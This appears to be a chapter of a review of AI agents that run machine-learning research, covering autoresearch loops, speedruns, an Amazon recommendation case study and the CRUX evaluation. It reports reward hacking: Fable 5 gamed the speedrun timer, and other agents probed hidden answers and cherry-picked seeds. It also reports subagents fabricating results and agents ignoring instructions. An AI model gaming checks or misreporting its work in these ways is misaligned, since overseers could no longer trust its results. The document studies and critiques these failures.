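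The demonstration looks less dramatic when compared with PostTrainBench, in which Rank and colleagues got 26.0% on GPQA from the same base model without any training, by putting a few examples in the prompt. About 16 of the 22 points gained therefore probably came from fixing the formatting, which the agent had done by the third hour. The other six points are better evidence of the agent's ability, though they come from a single run that Hugging Face chose to show.

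## Improving one measured score through repeated experiments

A fine-tuning job like those in PostTrainBench has many different parts, but in some machine-learning projects the agent does little besides repeatedly changing the training code, running it, and checking whether a score improved. Agents have kept such projects going for more than a week. They do best when each experiment is short and the score is hard to raise without a real improvement.

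### The autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was one of OpenAI's founding employees, published the best-known version in March 2026 as *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). Three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the score, and the agent may not touch it. The second holds the entire training program for a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the person writes and improves. The agent then works through a loop:

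1. It reads the instructions and earlier results and chooses a change, such as making the network deeper.
2. It edits the training program and saves the new version.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. It reads off the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.
5. If the loss is lower than the best so far, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It logs the result either way.
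6. It starts again.

Karpathy measures the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text. Because every run gets the same five minutes, a larger model scores better only if it learns enough to make up for being slower. The fixed time also means the best program on one processor may not be the best on another. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

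*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes Karpathy's own trial, in which an agent ran 700 experiments in about two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that AutoML, the older practice of letting software search for good model designs and settings, already did much of this. Karpathy answered that AutoML was far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

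The score allows the agent to work alone for so long because the agent only has to compare two numbers, whereas in most research somebody has to judge whether a result is progress. A bad idea wastes five minutes, and restoring the old file removes it from the program, so mistakes don't accumulate. This depends on the score being quick to measure and trustworthy. If the agent can raise the score with a trick, or if a useless change looks good by chance, the agent keeps the change and builds on it for the rest of the night.

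People were already doing something similar in 2025 with ordinary coding agents. *Coding Agents and a Spooky Kaggle Challenge* (2025) is a first-hand report on four of them in an old contest from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The task was to tell whether Poe, Shelley or Lovecraft wrote a short passage. Each agent got ten rounds on a Mac mini and left notes for its next round. The score was log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers; lower is better. The median contestant had scored 0.419, and the top 10% required 0.294. OpenAI's Codex reached 0.359, Claude 0.372 and Cursor's agent 0.387, while Gemini, running on a smaller model, got 0.424.

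Each agent ran only once, so their ranking means little, but three of the four beat the median with hardly any setup. The agents also wasted time; Claude, for example, spent 2.3 hours on an elaborate way of combining models that did 10% worse than a simple blend. A person still had to clean up the redundant scripts and half-reorganized code the agents left behind, and check that no test data had leaked into training.

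### Speedruns

A speedrun is a contest to train a given model to a given quality in as little time or as few training steps as possible. The NanoGPT speedrun uses a language model with 124 million parameters. In one of its tracks, contestants try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps. They may not change the data or the model's architecture, so they work mainly on the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters at each step.

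In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect reports letting Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on this track for two weeks in the spring. The agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 processor-hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but also to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method. In its first session, Opus stopped by itself for a total of about 22 hours, despite instructions to continue.

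The agents relied heavily on other contestants' public submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger experiment in August, removed internet access. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 processors. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with seeds it could not choose, and the average loss had to be slightly below the target. This left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding by luck. The agents' starting program needed 3,290 steps under this rule, and the best human submission needed 2,600.

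The table gives some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, in training steps.

| Model | Record after 24 hours | Final record | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's scaffold) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
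| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Half of its gain came after the first day, so it used the extra time, unlike many agents on PostTrainBench. Its lead over Opus 5 is harder to interpret. After 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, but Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps at that point. Fable then worked three times as long. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so the results for most models come from the best of several runs.

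GPT-5.5 did far worse in August than in the spring. The August run was much shorter and the agent got no advice, but the missing public submissions probably explain a good part of the difference.

None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, the models mostly found the same ideas and differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run or mistook their own bugs for flaws in the idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with other seeds, retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. When Fable could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone.

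Fable 5 also took part in a speedrun on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 processor as quickly as possible, and the record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet. Only Fable beat the record, by 7.6%, with a time of 1.83 seconds. Its program trained the classifier first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and finally on the full 32 by 32, which reduced the computation needed for the early steps. This technique is common in speedruns with larger images but was new to this contest. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it, while Opus and GPT-5.5 considered it but never tried it.

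The timing program used during the runs had shown an improvement of 22%. Much of the difference was reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Fable prepared all the training images before the timer started. It resubmitted the same program hoping to get a faster machine, and in one run it let the processor cool for 60 seconds before the timed part. It often used these tricks after it had declared the work finished and the scaffold had prompted it to keep improving. In its notes, it called only the real speedups "genuine". The testers had to audit the code, remove the tricks and time the program 200 more times to measure the real improvement.

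### A research problem with a score

Speedruns are contests that many people have already worked on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers,

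$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They worked in parallel and shared findings on a forum, and their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they were free to invent methods and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turn the test set into a validation set.

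Some agents exploited the scoring directly. They trained with many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. They also worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. In the coding version of the task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

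Trying the methods on other tasks and models is a better test. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but the result would also fit if the agents had found something specific to two small models and one dataset.

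A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, addressed several of these weaknesses. Agents running on Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per experiment. They had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without making the model less capable, and a separate monitor read their code before each run. The top method beat the untrained model in all ten cases on a further benchmark that was hidden from the agents. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

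The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't consider this comparison fair, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

### Why the loop settles on small changes

Keep-or-revert search accepts a change only if the score improves at once. A small adjustment to a well-tuned program can do that, but a new optimizer usually can't because the learning rate and other settings still suit the old one. The agent then rejects the new optimizer without learning how well it would work with suitable settings. Prime Intellect saw this in the spring speedrun, where agents tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate and then dropped them.

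The search narrows further when the model keeps trying the same few kinds of change. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, saw this when they ran Karpathy's loop with a DeepSeek model for 30 experiments at a time. They then had the same model read the loop's code and write new rules for it, such as a ban on repeating recent changes. The average improvement rose from 0.009 to 0.045 bits per byte. However, each version had only three trials, and one of the trials with new rules improved by only 0.011. The starting score varied by 0.02 between trials, so the plain loop's 0.009 improvement may be mostly luck.

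*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) ran the loop for 50 experiments on each of four datasets. The loop again settled on a narrow set of techniques, and it did worse than ordinary automated tuning with the same number of trials. This gives Karpathy's AutoML critics some support, at least for tabular data.

Multi-branch search keeps several versions of the program in a tree, and the agent may continue from any of them, including one that scores below the current best. For example, the agent can give a new optimizer that starts out 2% worse five rounds of tuning on its own branch before giving up on it. Those five experiments could have gone into improving the best version instead. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) found that its tree-search agent often reached its best result in the middle or later part of a run, after earlier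 branches had ruled out weaker variants.

Whether the extra branches help depends on the task. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the score, the simple keep-or-revert loop improved the score by an average of 0.192 and the best tree search by 0.193. Another tree search, with a stronger theoretical basis, came last. The simple loop did well on tasks where small edits often helped, but got stuck where most edits failed.

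Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple loop and opens several branches when progress stops. It beat all six, but they designed it after analyzing the results on the same tasks, so it still needs testing on new ones.

Running several agents in parallel is another way to get branches, provided they don't all have the same idea. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline, but less than agents that each started from a different, deliberately vague direction. Different starting points may not help in general. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents different ideas from human researchers, the results did not improve.

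Running more branches has not so far led to fundamentally new methods on training tasks. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people chose none of the experiments after launch, and the agents combined known techniques. One run in *AutoRL* (2026), a multi-agent system that supervises reinforcement learning, continued for 14.7 days through 11 failures. Its agents were good at tuning and repair but could not devise different ways of learning.

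### When an experiment takes hours

Karpathy's loop works partly because a failed experiment wastes so little time. In three days, an agent can run 864 five-minute experiments one after another, but only nine that take eight hours.

Suppose that one run in five fails because of a bug, and that a second agent could find and fix the bug beforehand in ten minutes. If a run takes time $r$, a share $f$ of runs fails, and the check takes time $c$, then each useful result costs $r/(1-f)$ without the check and $r+c$ with it. The check saves time if

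$$c < \frac{f}{1-f}\,r$$

If one run in five fails, checking for bugs before each run saves time only if the check takes less than a quarter as long as the run, which is 75 seconds for a five-minute run and two hours for an eight-hour run. A ten-minute check before every five-minute run would cut the number of useful results in three days from about 690 to 288. The same check before every eight-hour run would raise the number from about seven to almost nine. These figures assume that a failed run uses its full time and that the check catches every bug. Real checks miss some bugs, and many bugs crash a run in its first minutes, so the benefit is usually smaller.

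### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report applying the loop to two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system over twelve weeks, with more than 220 experiments in all.

System A represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books likely to interest the same customer are close together. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Engineers had spent four weeks getting the score to 3.79%. One experiment takes 9 to 19 hours on several processors, and the agent rewrites the whole training program for each one.

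System B sorts books into groups, subgroups and smaller subgroups. Its main score is the average similarity of books within a group, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three levels. The agent changes only the settings and the model's architecture, and each experiment takes 6 to 52 minutes on a single processor. An experiment in System A costs about 760 times as much as one in System B.

Chandran and colleagues describe five ways in which the loop went wrong.

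| Failure | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | A job ran on one of its several processors for over ten hours | The agent doesn't take the limits of the hardware and software into account |
| Memory decay | The agent tried 100 passes over the data at least six times, although its instructions listed this as a known failure | The full history doesn't fit in the context window, and the agent persuades itself that this time is different |
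| Stagnation | Five experiments in a row moved the score by no more than 0.008 | The agent doesn't notice that a direction has stopped paying off |
| Ignoring cost | The agent proposed a model that needed much more memory without mentioning the expense | It doesn't weigh what it might learn against the computing cost |
| Metric fixation | The agent raised the similarity score by creating many tiny groups, some with a single book | It never questions the metric |

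The first four occurred in both systems. Infrastructure problems ruined 18% of the experiments in System A. In the worst run of System B they ruined 11 of 30, because the scoring program kept timing out until a person stepped in. Metric fixation appeared only in System B, which had several competing goals.

The first of three remedies was to check the code before running it. In System A, a second agent called the Code Fixer rewrites each training program to remove bugs, and it corrected 14 in its first pass. An earlier version only described the bugs and left the repairs to the first agent, which worked badly, partly because its messages were often malformed. System B needed no such check and restored the previous version after a failure, as the arithmetic above would suggest for short runs.

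The second remedy was to save each job's findings in permanent storage, where the next job could read them. This reduced repeated mistakes but did not end them. The six attempts at 100 passes, for example, happened despite a written warning.

The third was to redirect the search when it got stuck. Another agent, the Criticizer, suggests a different direction in a few sentences, but only if the best score has risen by less than 8%, in relative terms, over five experiments. Its most useful suggestion was that the problem lay in the input data and that the model needed information about which books people buy together. Over the next three experiments, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

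| System A | Best score | Relative to the engineers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' version | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, changing settings and architecture only | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, rewriting the code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The evidence for the remedies is weaker than the table suggests. Chandran and colleagues added the agents one after another during a single campaign, so later versions also benefited from what earlier ones had found. The 6.90% is the best result from 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, still a large improvement at 1.63 times what skilled engineers achieved in four weeks.

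In System A, the engineers' version covered only the 17% of books with purchase data. During an experiment on something else, the agent identified this gap and, without being asked, added a way to place the remaining books using their descriptions, which made coverage 5.8 times as large. It could do this because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

In System B, the agent raised the similarity score from 0.348 to 0.691 in the first phase. People then redirected the search three times, and the final score was 0.735. But in more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three of the team's criteria for usable groups at once. The team concluded that the criteria conflicted and solved the problem with a processing step outside the model, which the agent had no way to propose.

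Chandran and colleagues argue that the agents could not game their scores because they could not edit the scoring program. Their own example of the tiny groups contradicts this, as the agent got a better score for a worse result without changing that program. People noticed the problem when they inspected the output between runs, and they added a limit and another measure. All the reported gains are on offline scores, and trials with real customers were still under way.

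## Choosing what to try and when to give up on it

In most of the projects above, the agent could use a number to judge whether an experiment had helped. Many research questions have no such measure, so the researcher has to pick an idea, decide how thoroughly to test it, and judge from an unclear result whether to continue, improve the test or drop the idea. The most detailed evidence on how agents make these decisions comes from CRUX, a project led from Princeton University. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had the papers' own authors grade the results. These graders rejected both of the agents' papers, although the agents had done almost all of the engineering without help.

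Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Submitting AI-written papers to a conference is a weaker test, partly because developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewing is also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and repeating the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

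### Two questions without a score

The first question was about language models' personas, which are stable patterns of behavior such as cheerfulness or caution. Fine-tuning a model towards a trait changes its parameters, and researchers can treat that change as a direction in parameter space. The agent had to find out whether people could use these directions to measure, combine and control traits. It also had to test at least one behavior it had not trained.

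The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN takes labelled examples together with new rows and needs no further training, but its accuracy drops without warning when the new rows differ too much from the examples. The agent had to build a detector that raises an alarm when this happens but not when the data change harmlessly. The detector could use the model's internals but not the correct answers for the new rows, and it had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

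The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising solutions and helped set the budgets. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, credits for rented processors, and web access. They could start subagents and check their remaining time and money at any time. Their goal was a paper good enough for a top conference.

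Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions during the runs:

- They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions. After the patch, each crash restarted the agent with a short summary and its project files, which happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run.
- They extended the original 120-hour deadline by a day. Both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", and had listed what they would do with more time.
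- They asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the text was so hard to understand.

People also supplied credentials and set up the repositories. None of this help contained advice about the research questions.

### What the authors found

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
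| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas paper, saw no good reason for many of its choices. The agent picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. If a model trains on cheerful text and then uses more cheerful words, that may be little evidence of how it behaves in general.

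For the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's alternative detector, which used only the model's outputs, closely copied existing methods. It beat two published detectors on artificially altered data, but the agent had reimplemented one of them even though the original code was public. On real data, the score of the agent's detector fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

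Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected worse, predicting before the runs that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

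The agents were careful with individual results, too. Subagents misreported or made up results five times, and the main agent caught every case. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, though seven of 11 collaborators had expected some form of this. The only other lapse was that an agent saved an access token in its repository.

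The authors found a few minor results interesting. One concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave more broadly. The Personas agent trained models only on the style of a misaligned model and saw no harmful actions. Africa found this surprising but suspected that weak training data had prevented the harmful behavior. The agent's reviewer considered the result close to true by definition, since nothing in the training data was harmful.

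### How good ideas turned into weak papers

Both agents began with their most ambitious idea. Kirgis and colleagues knew from pilot runs that agents tend to settle on an approach too early, so the scaffold kept them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

The Personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It quickly tested the first, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. It had aimed to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviors, but gave up on this after one early test found no effect. It then used much of its computing time to confirm the negative result on larger models.

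A blind AI reviewer gave the draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded. One compared the agent's method with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals instead of its parameters. With equal training budgets, activation steering did just as well, which overturned the paper's main claim. The agent used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method. The test failed, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

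The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It never tried another. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the detector it was supposed to build could not exist, committing to this conclusion 40 hours earlier than planned. Nearly all of its evidence came from artificially shifted data. It used data with real shifts only at the end, to support the conclusion it had already reached.

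Small tests are a poor basis for such decisions. Let $p$ be the chance that an idea works before anyone tests it, $w$ the test's power (its chance of detecting an idea that works) and $\alpha$ its false-positive rate. After a test that finds no effect, the chance that the idea works anyway is

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{no effect}) = \frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

Six failures in quick, low-power tests hardly justify giving up on a research question, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are six independent ideas, each with a 20% chance of working, and tests with a 5% false-positive rate. Before testing, the chance that at least one idea works is 74%. If all six fail tests with 30% power, that chance is still 64%. If they all fail tests with 90% power, it drops to 14%.

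In Nguyen's experience, the signals the TabPFN agent tried don't work, so the agent was probably right to drop them. But it was wrong to treat them as representative of everything it had not tried.

### AI reviewers as a guide

The agents had no score, so their feedback came mainly from AI review. Each agent had a review subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the review subagents never recommended acceptance.

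The reviews found many of the problems that the human experts later raised.

| Human expert's criticism | What the agent's own reviewer had noted |
|---|---|
| The agent picked the five traits by hand | The traits were the "friendliest possible case" for the method |
| Counting words is a circular way to measure a trait | The word list may track the topic instead of the trait |
| A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish this |
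| The new detector adds little to earlier work | The paper largely confirms what people already believed |

The AI reviews listed these criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all roughly equal weight. They fixed the small problems but responded to the fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one. The revisions made the papers more accurate but no closer to answering the original questions.

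When reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most favorable one. The Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other tools and the agents' own reviewers were much more critical.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may be better at judging research than agents are at producing it, in which case developers could use the reviews to train better agents. Their test can't establish this because it used only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. It also needs good papers, such as the human originals. The AI reviewers were also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" where the human experts gave a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". An agent that believes its paper is nearly good enough has a reason to keep revising it instead of starting over.

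### Unused budgets and ignored instructions

The Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Both checked their budgets often, so they knew how much was left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text about people, who work much more slowly.

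Agents make better use of money when they have a score to raise. FrontierML, a benchmark described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), has 21 machine-learning tasks on which agents get $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The stronger agents reliably produced better models with more money. Similarly, Claude Fable 5 made half of its progress in the NanoGPT speedrun after the first day. In both cases the agent could measure the effect of further work, whereas the CRUX agents' only feedback was that their reviewers were still dissatisfied.

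The agents also broke several explicit rules. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used its credit for refine.ink, the strongest review tool available. Both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to instructions lost during compaction, but that may not fully explain it, since the Personas agent abandoned its 42-hour plan after five hours.

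Letting the model think longer helped. In two pilot runs on the same questions without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and finished within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues didn't consider the resulting papers worth showing to the authors. They then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems.

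### The same question for GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. If the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper and then told the agent to continue.

This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing one at a larger scale and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The agent did find and use a dataset with a real shift, which was a clear improvement. But its paper still made no new contribution, had badly formatted figures, and reported a negative result from experiments that were too small. This assessment comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who include no graded review by Nguyen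 of this paper.

One agent left most of its money unspent and the other ran out early, yet both produced much the same kind of paper. A larger budget alone would therefore probably not have solved the problem.

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 may be hard to test fairly because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Princeton University described a plan for new CRUX experiments every one to two months. But on November 10, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still cited only the first results on AI research. So GPT-6 Astra and later models have not yet had a shadow evaluation.

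### Why the agents got stuck

The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", a failure to move away from an early conclusion. The study's design may also have contributed, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

The need to produce a paper may explain why the TabPFN agent presented its failed attempts as a general negative result, but not why the Personas agent abandoned two methods after five hours. The Personas agent had nearly the whole project ahead of it, so needing a paper was a good reason to keep looking.

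A lack of initial ideas is also an unlikely cause, because the authors thought the first hypotheses were good. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found something similar with newer models. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. The models also ranked their proposals and predicted the outcomes before any experiments were run. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and thought 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

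The models were worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The models' predictions were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The auditors were language models too, including two of the six that Kanke tested, so their judgments of value may differ from an expert's.

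The most direct evidence is for poor judgment. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 decisions from 26 research projects in which a senior researcher had corrected an agent's plan. They showed other models the project's records up to that point, the original plan and the corrected one, and asked which plan was better. The models didn't have to think of the alternative themselves, so a lack of creativity can't explain a wrong choice. At medium reasoning effort, four of the five models chose the corrected plan less than half the time. The best result in any setting was 63.5%, compared with 73.4% for researchers who were new to the project.

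In one of these projects, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent wanted to switch to a larger model. The researcher kept the small model and asked for tasks that suited it. The scoring program was later found never to have extracted the answers from the model's output. In another project, an agent simulating cloth had set four of six parameters to zero in every run. The fitted values of the other two kept landing at the edge of the allowed range, and the agent proposed to search that range more finely. The researcher told it to fit all six. The agent had chosen the four zeros itself, and nobody had measured them.

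These cases don't show that most of an agent's plans are bad, because each comes from a moment when a person saw a need for correction. Sun and colleagues also kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied. The comparison between models and people is more informative, since both saw the same cases.

Sun and colleagues also found evidence for lock-in. At medium effort, every model chose better without the project's records than with them. The records contain the original agent's reasons for its plan, and reading them may be enough to make another model repeat the same mistake. The CRUX agents could have restarted the research with subagents that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, so it is hard to know whether they had run out of ideas or had not looked for new ones. If the records do bias a model towards the old plan, a restart would work best with a subagent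 that gets the research question but not the project's history.

### How far to trust the study

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues point out that all five of their runs, including the pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. That makes a fluke less likely, but all five used the same two questions, and both required a new method. Agents might do better on research that extends existing work in small steps.

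The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred solutions, and were coauthors of the CRUX study. But several of the faults they found are easy to confirm without relying on their judgment, so the rejections are more certain than the exact grades. For example, a handful of failed signals doesn't rule out all others, as the agents' own reviewers had already said.

Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that this could have influenced the work and say they sought collaborators with other views. Twelve collaborators recorded predictions beforehand, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The team released its reviews,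 survey answers and run logs, except for the detailed logs and agent-written paper for the question that was not yet public.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that a better scaffold might have prevented the failures. When asked whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failed run, three of the twelve collaborators said yes and eight said maybe. A reader of the essay argued that knowing when to stop exploring, or when work is good enough, depends on the whole system and not just on the model. The run in Codex only partly addresses this, because the team spent less time refining that scaffold and tried only one question on it. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, AutoTrainess raised scores just by making agents follow a sensible routine. A scaffold could likewise require a test of a certain size before an agent may drop an idea. The 48-hour rule was a similar attempt, but another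 copy of the same model could waive it.

### Why mathematics is different

Agents have had much more success with hard math problems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, three months after the CRUX study appeared, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

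The CRUX agents were worst at deciding whether they had adequately solved the problem. A proof checker such as Lean makes that decision for the agent, and it rejects a proof with a gap no matter how carefully the agent describes the gap. An agent can also build safely on an intermediate result once it has proved it, whereas the Personas agent spent days building on a claim that a fairer experiment then overturned.

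In mathematics, a checker can't show an agent which approach to try, or whether a week without progress means the approach is hopeless. But bad choices matter less there than in experimental research, because a thousand agents can try a thousand approaches and the checker will confirm any that succeed. In experimental research, each approach may need hours on expensive processors, and the results are noisy. If agents test a hundred useless ideas with a false-positive rate of 5%, about five will look like successes, and someone then has to work out which apparent successes are real.

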